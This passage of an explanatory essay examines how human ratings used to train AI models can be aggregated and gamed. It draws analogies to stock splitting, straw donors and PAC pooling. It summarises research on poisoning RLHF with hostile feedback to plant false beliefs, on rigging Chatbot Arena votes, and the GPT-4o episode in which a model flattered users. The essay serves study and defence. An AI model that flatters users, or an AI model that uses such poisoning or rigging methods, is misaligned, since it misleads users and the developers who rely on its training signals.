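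Both kinds of rule can go badly wrong. Suppose there are ten raters and the rule always picks Dan's favourite answer. One answer is worth 1 to Dan and nothing to the others, and another is worth 0.99 to Dan and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks the first, which gives an average benefit of 0.1, when the second would have given 0.999. The second kind of rule, which can only choose between two answers, fails when both are worthless to everyone and a third would please them all.

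The theorem is this restrictive because it allows raters to have any preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that preferences are sums over fixed features and that the model chooses between two answers at a time, with some randomness. Raters then gain nothing by lying if each question goes to a randomly chosen rater and the model answers as that rater would. An answer that 60% of raters prefer appears 60% of the time. Exaggerating doesn't help, because only the direction of a preference counts. The developer doesn't need to run this lottery, since a single model can match its average effect on every rater, or come as close as the developer likes.

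Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF approaches this rule if raters choose consistently and users face the same pairs of answers as the raters did. This is consistent with the case of Ana, who won by lying about answers that had no chance. Her lie changed which of four answers had the most points, and in this model there are only ever two to choose from. A real language model chooses among a vast number of possible replies, so Ana's situation seems closer to practice.

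Even when raters are chosen at random, the worst case is bad. If a small group cares intensely about something and the majority leans slightly the other way, the model will mostly follow the majority, and the small group will lose a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, including comparisons of AI answers by 2,387 people. The worst case may therefore be uncommon, although the calculation described each answer by only 15 features.

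### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method accepts a small reward for lying in return for a much better result. It applies the median to each feature of an answer:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values every feature, and work out a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median value across raters. The margins of error make this a range instead of a single number.
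3. Choose the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

A rater who already values warmth more than the median rater does cannot raise the median by claiming to value it even more. Raters can still gain something by lying, because the estimates contain errors that a lie can exploit. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of ways the model might behave, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

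The proof assumes that the developer knows the relevant features and that how much a rater likes an answer is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, making a model warmer without making it wordier, for example, though warmth and wordiness often go together in real answers. The result approaches the best possible one only if the median rater's values come close to the average rater's as more people take part, and a passionate minority would prevent that.

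The number of comparisons the guarantee needs is a practical obstacle. With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the method is guaranteed to fall short of the best model by at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants and the coverage of the data. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten features and 10,000 raters, the second term falls to 1 only when each person makes about a billion comparisons. Because the formula is an upper limit, the method might do well with far fewer, but the guarantee would not ensure it. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved these results without testing the method on a language model.

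*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, a training method in which groups can still gain by misreporting, but only up to a limit. The limit applies when every group acts in its own interest, and finding a tighter one remains an open problem.

### What feedback has done to models

All these guarantees concern people who lie to get their way. In the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, ordinary users apparently pushed a model in a harmful direction by honestly giving a thumbs-up to agreeable answers. A cap on each person's influence stops one rater from outweighing 10,000, but it would have done little here because many users shared the same small bias.

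Users influenced that release a second time through a trial before launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and the company's launch process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A cap on the ratings used in training would not have limited users' influence through the trial.

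OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company changed the model's written instructions late on the Sunday after the release, then took about 24 hours to complete the full rollback. The quick reversal is reassuring, but it also shows that one company had complete control over the decision.

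To study deliberate manipulation, Hillel and colleagues trained two open 7-billion-parameter models, mostly on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth from a simulated hostile user and the rest ordinary. Before training, one model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it chose the claim in 51% to 65% of them, depending on the form of the hostile feedback. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the manipulation.

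Adding more ordinary feedback did not dilute the effect of hostile feedback much. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false answer 34% of the time before any hostile feedback and 73% of the time with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. By comparison, 100 hostile ratings would have moved an average of 10,000 ratings by about 0.02.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback did not counteract the false claim because it concerned other subjects. In the abortion example, a dishonest rater is one of 10,000 people answering the same question, but on an obscure subject there may be no other raters. If only 40 people rate answers about a subject, one of them can move its average by 0.05, even if the developer collects millions of ratings overall. For a cap to be meaningful, a developer would have to limit each person's share of the feedback on every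 subject, and decide where one subject ends and another begins.

The effect was much weaker outside multiple-choice tests. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the models returned to their original answers in every set-up with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after the standard training. Under DPO, a second training method, the false claim rose by about 11% in multiple-choice tests and appeared in 5% of open answers. These DPO figures are far lower than those from standard training, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

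The danger to a commercial chatbot therefore remains unmeasured. A filter for repetitive or suspicious feedback might stop most of this manipulation, or it might miss a patient user.

### Who decides how ratings count

Even with a perfect cap on every rater, a developer would still have a lot of freedom over the result. Suppose in the abortion example that 8,000 raters live in one country and each gives −0.2, while the other 2,000 live in another and each gives 0.6. The developer could combine their ratings in several reasonable ways.

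| Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average everyone's ratings | −0.04 |
| Average each country, then average the two countries | 0.2 |
| Take the median rating | −0.2 |
| Count each rating only as for (1) or against (−1), then average | −0.6 |

The ratings are identical in every row, but one rule gives a result in favour of sharing opinions and three give results against it, and the results differ widely in strength. Each rule has some merit. Averaging by country, for instance, stops the larger country from dominating a model that both use, but it also gives a rater in the smaller country four times as much influence as one in the larger. A developer that knew the ratings in advance could pick the rule that gave the answer it wanted, much as a mapmaker can draw districts of equal population to favour a chosen winner.

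The developer also chooses who rates and what they see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a platform's contracting process may select the raters, so the developer has shaped the preferences it observes before training begins. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that standard training implicitly decides how much each person counts, through who enters the pool and how many questions they answer. Explicit weights would "concentrate power in whoever sets them", they write, but at least other people could see the weights and object.

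Equal weights are not always the fairest choice. Among 2,387 people who compared AI answers, some were worse off under equal weighting than with a model that picked answers at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose setting a minimum benefit for each person and giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Raising this minimum lowers the average benefit. Unlike a cap on influence, a minimum benefit limits how much the majority can harm a person, but somebody still has to decide how high to set it.

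An election authority makes some of these choices too, but within rules that other institutions wrote and can enforce. Voters in Alabama could sue over unequal districts, and courts could order new ones. A rater who suspects that a developer weighted the wrong group usually has no way to find out and no court to go to. An election office also could not throw votes away because it disliked the result. OpenAI did override its users after the GPT-4o episode, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and in that case it was right to. Some of this discretion is necessary, because thumbs-up ratings are evidence about which answers help people, and evidence can mislead. But it would also let a company ignore feedback that was merely inconvenient.

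Developers publish little that would let anyone check how much one person's feedback can influence a model. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the weight of user feedback relative to its other reward signals, the number of people whose ratings count, or any limit on one person's share. In the first account, OpenAI says it plans to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour but doesn't explain how it would combine that feedback.

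To calculate one person's maximum influence, an outsider would need to know at least the number of raters on each subject, the limit per person, the weight of ratings against other signals, and how strongly training magnifies small differences. If ratings made up a tenth of the total reward in the abortion example, one person could move the combined score by only 0.00002 before training magnified the difference.

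A developer might reply that publishing the rule would help people cheat. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. This is a good reason to keep a rule secret if it is easy to manipulate, but a weaker one if the developer can prove that no rater, even one who knows the rule, can gain much by lying.

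## Splitting one person into many: straw donors, divided shares and fake accounts

A limit on each person's influence gives people a reason to pose as several people. In the abortion example, suppose 10,000 honest raters produce an average of 0, and one person then opens 500 fake accounts that all rate 1. The average rises to 500/10,500, or about 0.048, though each account gives only one rating between −1 and 1. That is about 240 times the 0.0002 by which one honest person could move the average. Shareholders, landowners and campaign donors did much the same long before online accounts existed, and legislators tried several remedies.

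### Shareholders who lent out their stock

The East India Company, which ran Britain's trade with India, gave one vote to each shareholder with at least £500 of its stock, however much they held. A shareholder with £10,000 could control 20 votes by transferring £500 to each of 19 friends shortly before a meeting and taking it back afterwards. People at the time called this splitting stock. In the 1763 contest for control of the company, Robert Clive, who had won Bengal for it, put about £100,000 into creating some 200 votes. His side lost, partly because his rivals were splitting stock too.

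Parliament responded in 1767 with an act that called splitting a "most unfair and mischievous practice". The act let shareholders in trading companies vote only after holding their stock for six months, unless they had acquired it in a way that was hard to fake, such as by inheritance or marriage. Owners who had been able to lend stock for a few days at almost no cost now had to leave it in a friend's name for half a year, and the friend might die, go bankrupt or refuse to give it back. They also had to plan the votes before knowing what issues the meeting would decide.

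Owners willing to wait could still split their stock, and in 1773 Parliament extended the East India Company's holding period to a year. It also raised the minimum holding for a vote to £1,000 and gave larger holders more votes, up to four for £10,000. This made splitting less rewarding, since dividing £10,000 of stock had previously turned one vote into 20 but now turned four into ten. The reform did this partly by giving rich shareholders some of the extra votes they had been getting by splitting, and the higher minimum took the vote from more than 1,200 smaller shareholders.

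In *Pender v. Lushington* (1877), an English court let shareholders openly split their holdings to get around a voting cap. The company's rules gave each member one vote for every ten shares, up to 100 votes. Some large shareholders transferred shares to nominees, who held them on the owners' behalf. The chairman refused to count the nominees' votes, but the judge, Sir George Jessel, ordered the company to accept them. He reasoned that the company had to treat the people on its register as its members, whatever their reasons for voting. An owner of 10,000 shares could therefore have 100 votes under one name, or 1,000 by dividing the shares equally among ten.

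An Ontario court in 1885 thought the English judges had taken this right to "almost an extreme length", according to an extract in Alexi's *Can a shareholder of a company with more than 1,000 shares transfer*. But Jessel's ruling followed from the company's own rules, which capped the votes of each registered member. To cap the votes of each owner, the company would have needed a rule about nominees and a way to find out who they were acting for. A limit of ten ratings per account has the same weakness, because one person can control several accounts.

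### Land divided to make voters

In English county elections, a man could vote if he owned freehold land worth 40 shillings a year. A large landowner could create extra voters by granting small plots to friends or dependants, who voted as he wished and later returned the land. Critics called the resulting votes "faggot votes". William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard eighteenth-century account of English law, describes two rules against them. A voter normally had to have owned the land for twelve months, and any secret agreement to return it was void, so the voter could keep it.

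The second rule was clever because it gave the landowner a reason to distrust his accomplice, but it could only work if he needed one. Someone who creates 500 fake accounts has no partners who might keep the property or tell the police.

### Straw donors

A straw donor lets someone else make a political contribution in their name. US federal law forbids making a contribution in another person's name, letting someone else use your name to make one, or knowingly accepting such a contribution. Under the limits for 2025–2026, a person who wanted to give a candidate $70,000 would need ten names, including their own.

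In 2012 the political commentator Dinesh D'Souza wanted to give more than the law allowed to Wendy Long, a Republican running for the Senate in New York. He asked two people to give $10,000 each, on behalf of themselves and their spouses, and paid them back. D'Souza pleaded guilty in 2014, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation, including eight months in a supervised centre, and a $30,000 fine. President Trump pardoned him in 2018.

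A much larger scheme involved the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Prosecutors alleged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues made more than 300 political contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, in other people's names or with company money. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, pleaded guilty to taking part and to a separate banking offence, and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because of the terms of his extradition, but a jury convicted him of fraud. The false names helped hide the source of the money, which mattered even for contributions that had no legal limit.

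The FBI said it found D'Souza's scheme during a routine review of campaign filings. Campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so investigators can notice when a junior employee and a spouse both give the maximum on the same day as their boss. FTX's scheme emerged after the company went bankrupt, when investigators got its records and insiders began to cooperate. It might have stayed hidden for much longer if FTX had survived, and nobody knows how many straw donors go undetected.

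### Why fake accounts are harder to contain

Every straw donor is a real person who could confess, but one person can cheaply make many fake accounts without involving anyone else. The effect of these accounts depends on how many honest people take part. The table assumes that honest people's ratings average 0 and that 500 fake accounts each give a rating of 1.

| Honest raters | Average after the fake ratings |
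|---|---|
| 40 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 |

A developer could almost ignore the attack if a million people rated the question, but the fake accounts would decide the result on an obscure subject with 40 raters.

Using the median instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 honest raters, the 500 fake ratings would shift the median 250 places up the ranked list of honest ratings. If honest opinions were spread evenly from −1 to 1, that would move it by 0.05, about as far as the average. Randomizing the decision with the exponential mechanism doesn't solve it either. With ε = 0.1 and honest ratings that sum to 0, the model would share opinions half the time. The fake accounts raise the sum to 500 and make that outcome practically certain, because the mechanism limits the effect of each report, not the combined effect of 500.

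In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied rules for choosing between two options that treat both alike and never let anyone gain by staying away or by voting under extra names. He proved that the most responsive such rule follows a unanimous vote and tosses a fair coin whenever there is any disagreement. One dissenter among 10,000 raters would reduce the decision to a coin toss. A developer that wants feedback to have more influence than that has to find out, at least roughly, which accounts belong to the same person.

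### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and then the site reveals the names. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. The votes do not directly train the models, but a high rank is good advertising, so developers have a motive to cheat.

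In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Google, several universities and elsewhere estimated how many dishonest votes would change the ranking. They first showed that a determined voter can recognize the models even when their names are hidden. They then simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the site's records, with about 1.7 million votes, leaving the real ranking unchanged.

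Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. Moving the lowest-ranked model the researchers examined up four places, from 129th to 125th, took only 381, because that model had fewer honest votes to outweigh. The researchers write that a move of one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their own results the third-placed model, which had more than 77,000 votes, needed 3,125 to fall to fourth. An attacker would also have to go through many comparisons between other models, so lifting the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 interactions with the site, which would be hard to hide.

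*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports, also from simulation, that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other study's. Min and colleagues count every comparison in which the attacker takes part, so their "votes" correspond to the other study's interactions. In their main test, under ideal conditions, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places, against about four for the simpler approach that Huang and colleagues had studied. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the gain was three to five places on average.

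Chatbot Arena already used software to detect bots, limited how often one visitor could vote, looked for unusual voters and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the site's developers in August 2024 and worked with them on further defences, including logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from programs). The developers said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

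Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of an attack. Leaving out the fixed cost of preparing it, this is

cost = (number of votes / votes allowed per account) × price of an account + number of votes × price of a vote

If an attacker needs 3,000 votes and each account may cast 100, they need 30 accounts. Cutting the limit to ten votes raises this to 300 accounts, which would cost $300 at $1 each or $6,000 at $20 each. A limit on votes per account therefore gives little protection when accounts are cheap. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 in total without any defences.

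Defences based on voting patterns worked only partly. A test for users whose choices differ from everyone else's caught careless attackers but could miss those who imitated ordinary voters. Huang and colleagues found that publishing a slightly altered ranking would help to expose imitators, but readers would get a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes. At their strictest setting, the site would ignore a vote for any model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. The best attacks they tested still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten at the loosest setting. The filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

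Even a perfect test for fake accounts wouldn't stop someone from paying real people to vote on the site. Huang and colleagues concede that stopping a rich enough attacker is almost impossible, and aim only to make attacks more expensive.

### Bots in public consultations

Public consultations have faced the same problem. In October 2023 the UK government asked for views on smoking and youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses, identified 90,835 of them (about 76%) as coming from automated programs, and analysed the remaining 27,921, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

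Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore used a freedom of information request to study the bots and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that almost all the automated responses dealt with disposable vapes and opposed the restrictions. About 80% of the valid responses were in favour of restrictions. If the automated responses had been counted, about 81% of respondents would have appeared to oppose them, according to the account of the paper in Bot Mutiny's blog *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

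These bots were crude. The UK government said that their answers did not follow the path the form set for human respondents, that many were identical, and that they came in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Nearly all answered just three questions and wrote no comments. Officials removed their responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. A program that submitted varied comments from thousands of addresses would have been much harder to spot.

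Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the health department refused to release the technical data behind it. They also could not say who had sent the responses. Bot Mutiny notes that the press described the programs as AI, while the paper does not say what technology produced them. The department's account is plausible because the patterns were obvious. Still, an organization that alone decides which responses are fake could dismiss unwelcome ones by calling them fake.

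The University of Bath describes this as the first documented case in a formal public health consultation, but an earlier American case casts some doubt on that. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* cites a watchdog group, Regulator Watch, which reported that a bot had sent the US Food and Drug Administration at least 255,000 anti-vaping comments in four days. The British case may be the first documented in a peer-reviewed study, and the two cases together suggest that both sides of the argument have used the method.

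People can also lend their names to a consultation, much as straw donors do. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) reports complaints to Ireland's Department of Health from customers who said a vaping company had offered vouchers and discounts for submissions. Some said shop staff had sent responses for them without telling them what the answers were. These customers were real people, so a test for bots would not have excluded them. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that an investigation by two Dutch news organizations found the tobacco company had used AI to produce hundreds of fake "citizen" responses to a European Union consultation.

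Because a consultation is not a vote, officials may give one good argument more weight than 90,000 identical ticks. A training process that adds up ratings has no such judgement built in, so fake responses can do more harm in training unless staff find them first.

### Waiting periods and fees

The simplest remedy is a waiting period, in which a developer ignores ratings from any account less than six months old, as Parliament did with new shareholders. This would stop someone who reacted to a news story by opening 500 accounts that evening. But the eighteenth-century rule worked partly because valuable stock had to stay in another person's name for months. An empty account costs nothing to keep, so an attacker could open thousands now and use them next year. A waiting period would also exclude honest newcomers for six months, and they may notice problems that regular users have learned to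 put up with.

A fee adds a cost to waiting. If only subscribers paying $20 a month could rate, 500 accounts would cost $10,000 a month. A company with a large commercial interest in a model's answers could easily afford that, but $20 a month may be too much for a student in a poor country. The developer would then have replaced the problem of fake accounts with one of unequal wealth.

### Identity checks and personhood credentials

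Elections guard against false identities with a register, which an official body compiles and other people can challenge. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur, who introduced in print the term Sybil attack for one party posing as many, showed that an online system can almost never rule out such attacks unless a trusted body vouches for identities. A developer could ask raters for a phone number or a passport. Huang and colleagues consider requiring a login the most effective way to raise the price of an account, since most honest users already have an email address or phone number.

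These checks can exclude people who have no passport or who share a phone. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently when they are no longer anonymous, which would change the ratings. Someone might rate an answer about abortion or an illness honestly only if no company could connect the rating to their name.

Personhood credentials are meant to stop one person from posing as many. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described the idea in a 2024 paper. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. The website sees the same code each time the holder returns, but cannot match it with the code another website sees. An AI developer could therefore limit each person to ten ratings without learning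 anyone's name.

The credential shows that a real person obtained it, but not that the same person is using it. A holder could sell or lend it, as the nominees in *Pender v. Lushington* lent their names. If a developer accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to get one from each. People without a credential would have no influence unless the developer gave them another way to take part.

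The issuer also gains power, because it decides whose ratings can be counted. The best-known private scheme, World, issues credentials after scanning people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of World's founders. If OpenAI used World to decide whose ratings to count, people with ties to Altman would control both the list of eligible raters and the counting of their ratings.

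### Inviting people to take part

A developer can choose whom to ask instead of accepting everyone and looking for fakes afterwards. Opening 500 accounts then achieves nothing, because none of them is invited. *Attack of the bots* illustrates the difference with an online health survey that drew 13 responses in six months, mostly from people living near the recruitment site and all apparently genuine. After someone posted the link on social media, more than 500 responses arrived in a single hour and more than 2,000 in a single day, many with illogical or identical answers.

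Unlike bot filters, invitations also address the problem that volunteers are unrepresentative. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals whose responses the UK government accepted as genuine, but only 26% of the population. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents and 8.7% of the population.

Sampling adds some random error. If a developer invited 1,000 people at random to rate the abortion question and half of them answered −1 and half 1, the average would usually fall within about 0.06 of the true one. That is slightly more than the 0.048 by which 500 fake accounts could move a poll of 10,000, but nobody can choose the direction of a random error, as an attacker can with fake ratings. Each invited person can also move the average by more, up to 0.002 instead of 0.0002, so it matters more that each one is real.

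The names must come from a list of people, not a list of accounts. If a developer picked 1,000 accounts at random from the 10,500 in the example, about 48 would be fake, and the expected average would still be 0.048.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried an invited group. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, and the organizers screened for some familiarity with AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into written principles and trained a model on them. Each person could submit many proposals but vote only once on each.

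In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge model answers on sensitive subjects. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then adopted some of the resulting suggestions and declined others.

Both companies chose whom to ask, which would have kept out fake accounts. But neither group was a random sample of the people the models affect. Anthropic asked only people in the United States, and it screened for familiarity with AI, which left out people who hardly knew it but might still receive a letter or medical leaflet that it wrote. A thousand people are also too few to represent the many languages and countries in which OpenAI's products are available. Both projects concerned principles, and there is no sign that either company has replaced its everyday thumbs-up ratings with feedback from an invited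 group.

A developer could use open feedback to find mistakes, because a single report of a wrong drug dose is useful even if nobody else noticed the error, and staff can check it. Invited groups are better for questions such as how often a model should share opinions, where the number of people on each side matters.

Survey panels also have fake participants. Many people join several panels to earn money, and some now let AI answer for them. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers. Some pollsters avoid this by choosing postal addresses at random and writing to the people who live there. Each false participant then needs a real address that was selected, but the method is slow and expensive, and most people never reply to the letter.

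## Pooling through organizations: committees, bundlers and coordinated raters

A developer with a perfect list of real people could exclude every fake account, but 500 people on the list could still agree on what to report. Campaign donors have legally combined in much the same way for more than eighty years. Each gives no more than the limit, and the organizer who collects the gifts gains more standing with the candidate than any single donor could. Rules against this kind of pooling have worked best when officials could show that one organization controlled several others, and worst when donors merely shared a purpose.

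### Many committees for one candidate

In 1940 Congress amended the Hatch Act to bar anyone from giving a federal candidate or political committee more than $5,000 a year. But a donor could still give $5,000 to each of several committees working for the same candidate, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization.

The limit failed in its first election. A Senate committee found that the du Pont family had legally given $187,000, the Pews $100,000 and the Rockefellers $59,000, according to *Act Ineffective* (1941), a newspaper cable from Washington. If the limit had applied to each person's total, the du Ponts would have needed 38 donors to give that much. Many gifts went to state and local committees, and both parties also moved money by lending it to such committees. The same law allowed a party committee to spend $3 million a year, yet the Republicans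 spent $16.6 million and the Democrats $6.1 million.

The law capped how much a donor could give to each recipient, but anyone could set up another recipient. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it allowed each user ten ratings a month in each of its products and then trained one model on all the ratings.

### Political action committees and the shared limit

PACs reversed the 1940 arrangement by having many donors give to one committee. Unions created them after Congress barred unions in 1943 from giving directly to federal campaigns, according to Infoplease's *Campaign-Finance Reform*. The 1974 law let a PAC give a candidate $5,000 per election, five times an individual's $1,000. If 1,000 union members each pay $20, their PAC can give two candidates the maximum for both the primary and the general election. The number of registered PACs rose from about 600 at the end of 1974 to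 more than 4,000 ten years later.

A company with 50 subsidiaries could have created 50 PACs and given one candidate $250,000 per election. Congress prevented this in 1976 by making all committees that one company or union sets up, finances or controls share a single limit, so the 50 PACs together could give a candidate $5,000 per election. The FEC looks for signs of common control, such as overlapping officers, power over the other committee's staff, transfers of money and similar patterns of giving.

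The shared limit has worked fairly well against simple copying, because a company's ownership of its subsidiaries leaves records. It doesn't apply to separate organizations with the same aims. Ten national unions may each give a candidate $5,000, even if their leaders meet every week to discuss whom to support. A leadership PAC, which an officeholder uses mainly to support colleagues, also falls outside the shared limit. Since 2003 the FEC has not counted it as part of the officeholder's campaign, so a donor who has given the campaign $7,000 may give the leadership PAC another $5,000 a year.

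### Bundlers and the earmarking rule

In bundling, an organizer collects many gifts, each within the limit, and takes credit for the total. George W. Bush's 2000 campaign gave the title of Pioneer to supporters who raised $100,000. The limit was then $1,000, so a Pioneer needed at least 100 donors. The campaign gave its fundraisers tracking numbers so it could credit them for each cheque. *The Washington Post* found in 2004 that 104 of the 246 Pioneers it identified later received a government job or appointment. Some were prominent Republicans who might have received one anyway, so the count doesn't show that fundraising earned them the posts. Since 2007 campaigns have had to name lobbyists who bundle large sums, but they can keep other bundlers' names private.

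When the organizer handles the money, the earmarking rule counts each gift against the original donor's limit. The gift also counts against the organizer's limit, but only if the organizer controls which candidate receives it. The organizer must report who gave and who received each gift, but may forward any number of gifts from donors who haven't reached the limit. If 500 people each give $3,500, the organizer delivers $1.75 million, 350 times what a PAC may give from its own funds.

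The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which lobbies for close relations between the United States and Israel, shows how much this difference matters. contributions.fyi's *American Israel Public Affairs Committee* lists $7.1 million in gifts from its PAC to 403 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026. Using the PAC's FEC filing up to 31 July 2026, Moore (2026), in *Here Is How Much AIPAC Has Given to Every Member of Congress*, found that it had directed $45.9 million to members, their caucus PACs and other candidates in the 2026 cycle alone. Individuals had earmarked nearly all of that money.

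Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *AIPAC to halt direct campaign contributions and candidate endorsements* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 AIPAC told its members it would stop endorsing candidates, giving to them from its PAC and earmarking members' gifts. It will organize members to give to candidates directly, as it did before it created the PAC in 2021, and will keep its super PAC. The Jewish Press' *AIPAC Says it Will Stop Endorsing, Making Direct Political Donations* (2026) points out that candidates will no longer have to label these gifts as money AIPAC raised. Campaign reports will still name the donors but won't connect them to AIPAC.

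AIPAC said the change would expand individual giving. *AIPAC Isn’t Retreating. Here’s How It’s Already Shaping the Next Congress* (Lacy, 2026), a critical account, says the group is "going underground" because its name had become a liability with voters. Both explanations may be true. AIPAC says its members gave candidates more than $90 million in the 2026 cycle. Future totals like this will be harder for outsiders to check, because a gift sent straight to a candidate doesn't show who prompted it.

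The earmarking rule has exposed large bundlers who forward money openly, but it is weak against hints and shared understandings. *Judicial Standards for the Anti-Circumvention Rationale in Campaign Finance* (Ansari 2016) quotes the Supreme Court's 2001 remark that the rule would catch "only the most clumsy attempts". It also cites a complaint by Trevor Potter, a former FEC chairman, that the commission almost never investigated violations. In *NRSC v. FEC* the Court nevertheless relied on the earmarking rule as one of the main safeguards against evasion.

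### Parties as collectors

Soft money was money that parties raised outside the federal limits, officially for general purposes such as registering voters. The FEC allowed it from the late 1970s, and for the 2000 election the national parties raised about $495 million of it, including gifts from companies and unions that could not legally give to federal candidates. The parties spent much of it on advertisements that praised or attacked a candidate without telling anyone how to vote.

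In 2002, Congress barred the national parties from raising soft money and restricted its use by state and local parties, in case donors turned to them next. The Supreme Court explained that "money, like water, will always find an outlet" (quoted in Ansari) when it upheld nearly all of these rules in 2003.

The ban ended soft money in the national parties. They still raised more from capped gifts alone for the 2004 election than they had from capped and uncapped gifts together for 2000. Some of the largest donors moved to outside groups. In 2014 Congress loosened the limits by creating extra party accounts for conventions, legal disputes and buildings. In 2026 a donor who gave the maximum to all three accounts could give a party's main national committee $443,000 in total that year.

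Candidates and their parties can raise money together through joint fundraising committees. Before *McCutcheon*, a donor could give parties and PACs a combined total of no more than $74,600 over two years, enough to give $10,000 each to seven state parties but not to all 50.

State parties may pass their shares of a joint fund to the national party without limit. *Politico* reported in 2016 that they had kept less than 1% of the $61 million that Hillary Clinton's joint fund had raised by then. These state parties served much the same purpose as the extra committees of 1940. In *NRSC v. FEC*, the lawyers Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expect joint fundraising to grow now that a national party can spend freely in coordination with its candidates, and they expect closer scrutiny of gifts to parties for signs of earmarking.

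### The case for pooling

Unlike a straw donor, a union member who gives $20 to the union's PAC is giving their own money to a cause they support, and can stop at any time. Pooling matters most to people who have little to give. A cleaner's $20 will not get a senator's attention, but $5,000 from a union that represents thousands of cleaners might. If the law forbade such pooling, a lawyer who could afford to give $3,500 would have more influence relative to the cleaner.

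Pooling also gives the organizer power. A PAC's staff usually choose which candidates to support, and members decide only whether to give. Members may feel pressured to give, so federal law bars companies and unions from obtaining PAC contributions through threats or reprisals at work.

The political scientists La Raja and Schaffner defend parties in particular in *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015). They argue that a party mainly wants to win elections, so it supports moderates who can win close districts, while ideological donors and interest groups favour candidates who share their views. A strict limit on parties therefore leaves candidates more dependent on ideological money. Comparing the 50 states, La Raja and Schaffner found that independent spending by groups was more prominent where the law restricted parties, and that legislatures were less polarized where it favoured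 them. They recommend letting parties raise and spend more, though they acknowledge that their book can't fully settle the question of corruption.

This is reasonable evidence that strict party limits shift money to other groups, but weaker evidence that the shift causes polarization. States choose their own laws, and a state with strong, pragmatic parties may both write generous rules for them and elect more moderates. The political scientists Thomas Mann and Anthony Corrado replied in *Party Polarization and Campaign Finance* (Brookings Institution, 2014) that polarization has deeper causes and that parties now work closely with ideological groups instead of restraining them. Congress also became much more polarized during the 1990s, when the national parties could raise unlimited soft money.

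### Five hundred users who agree

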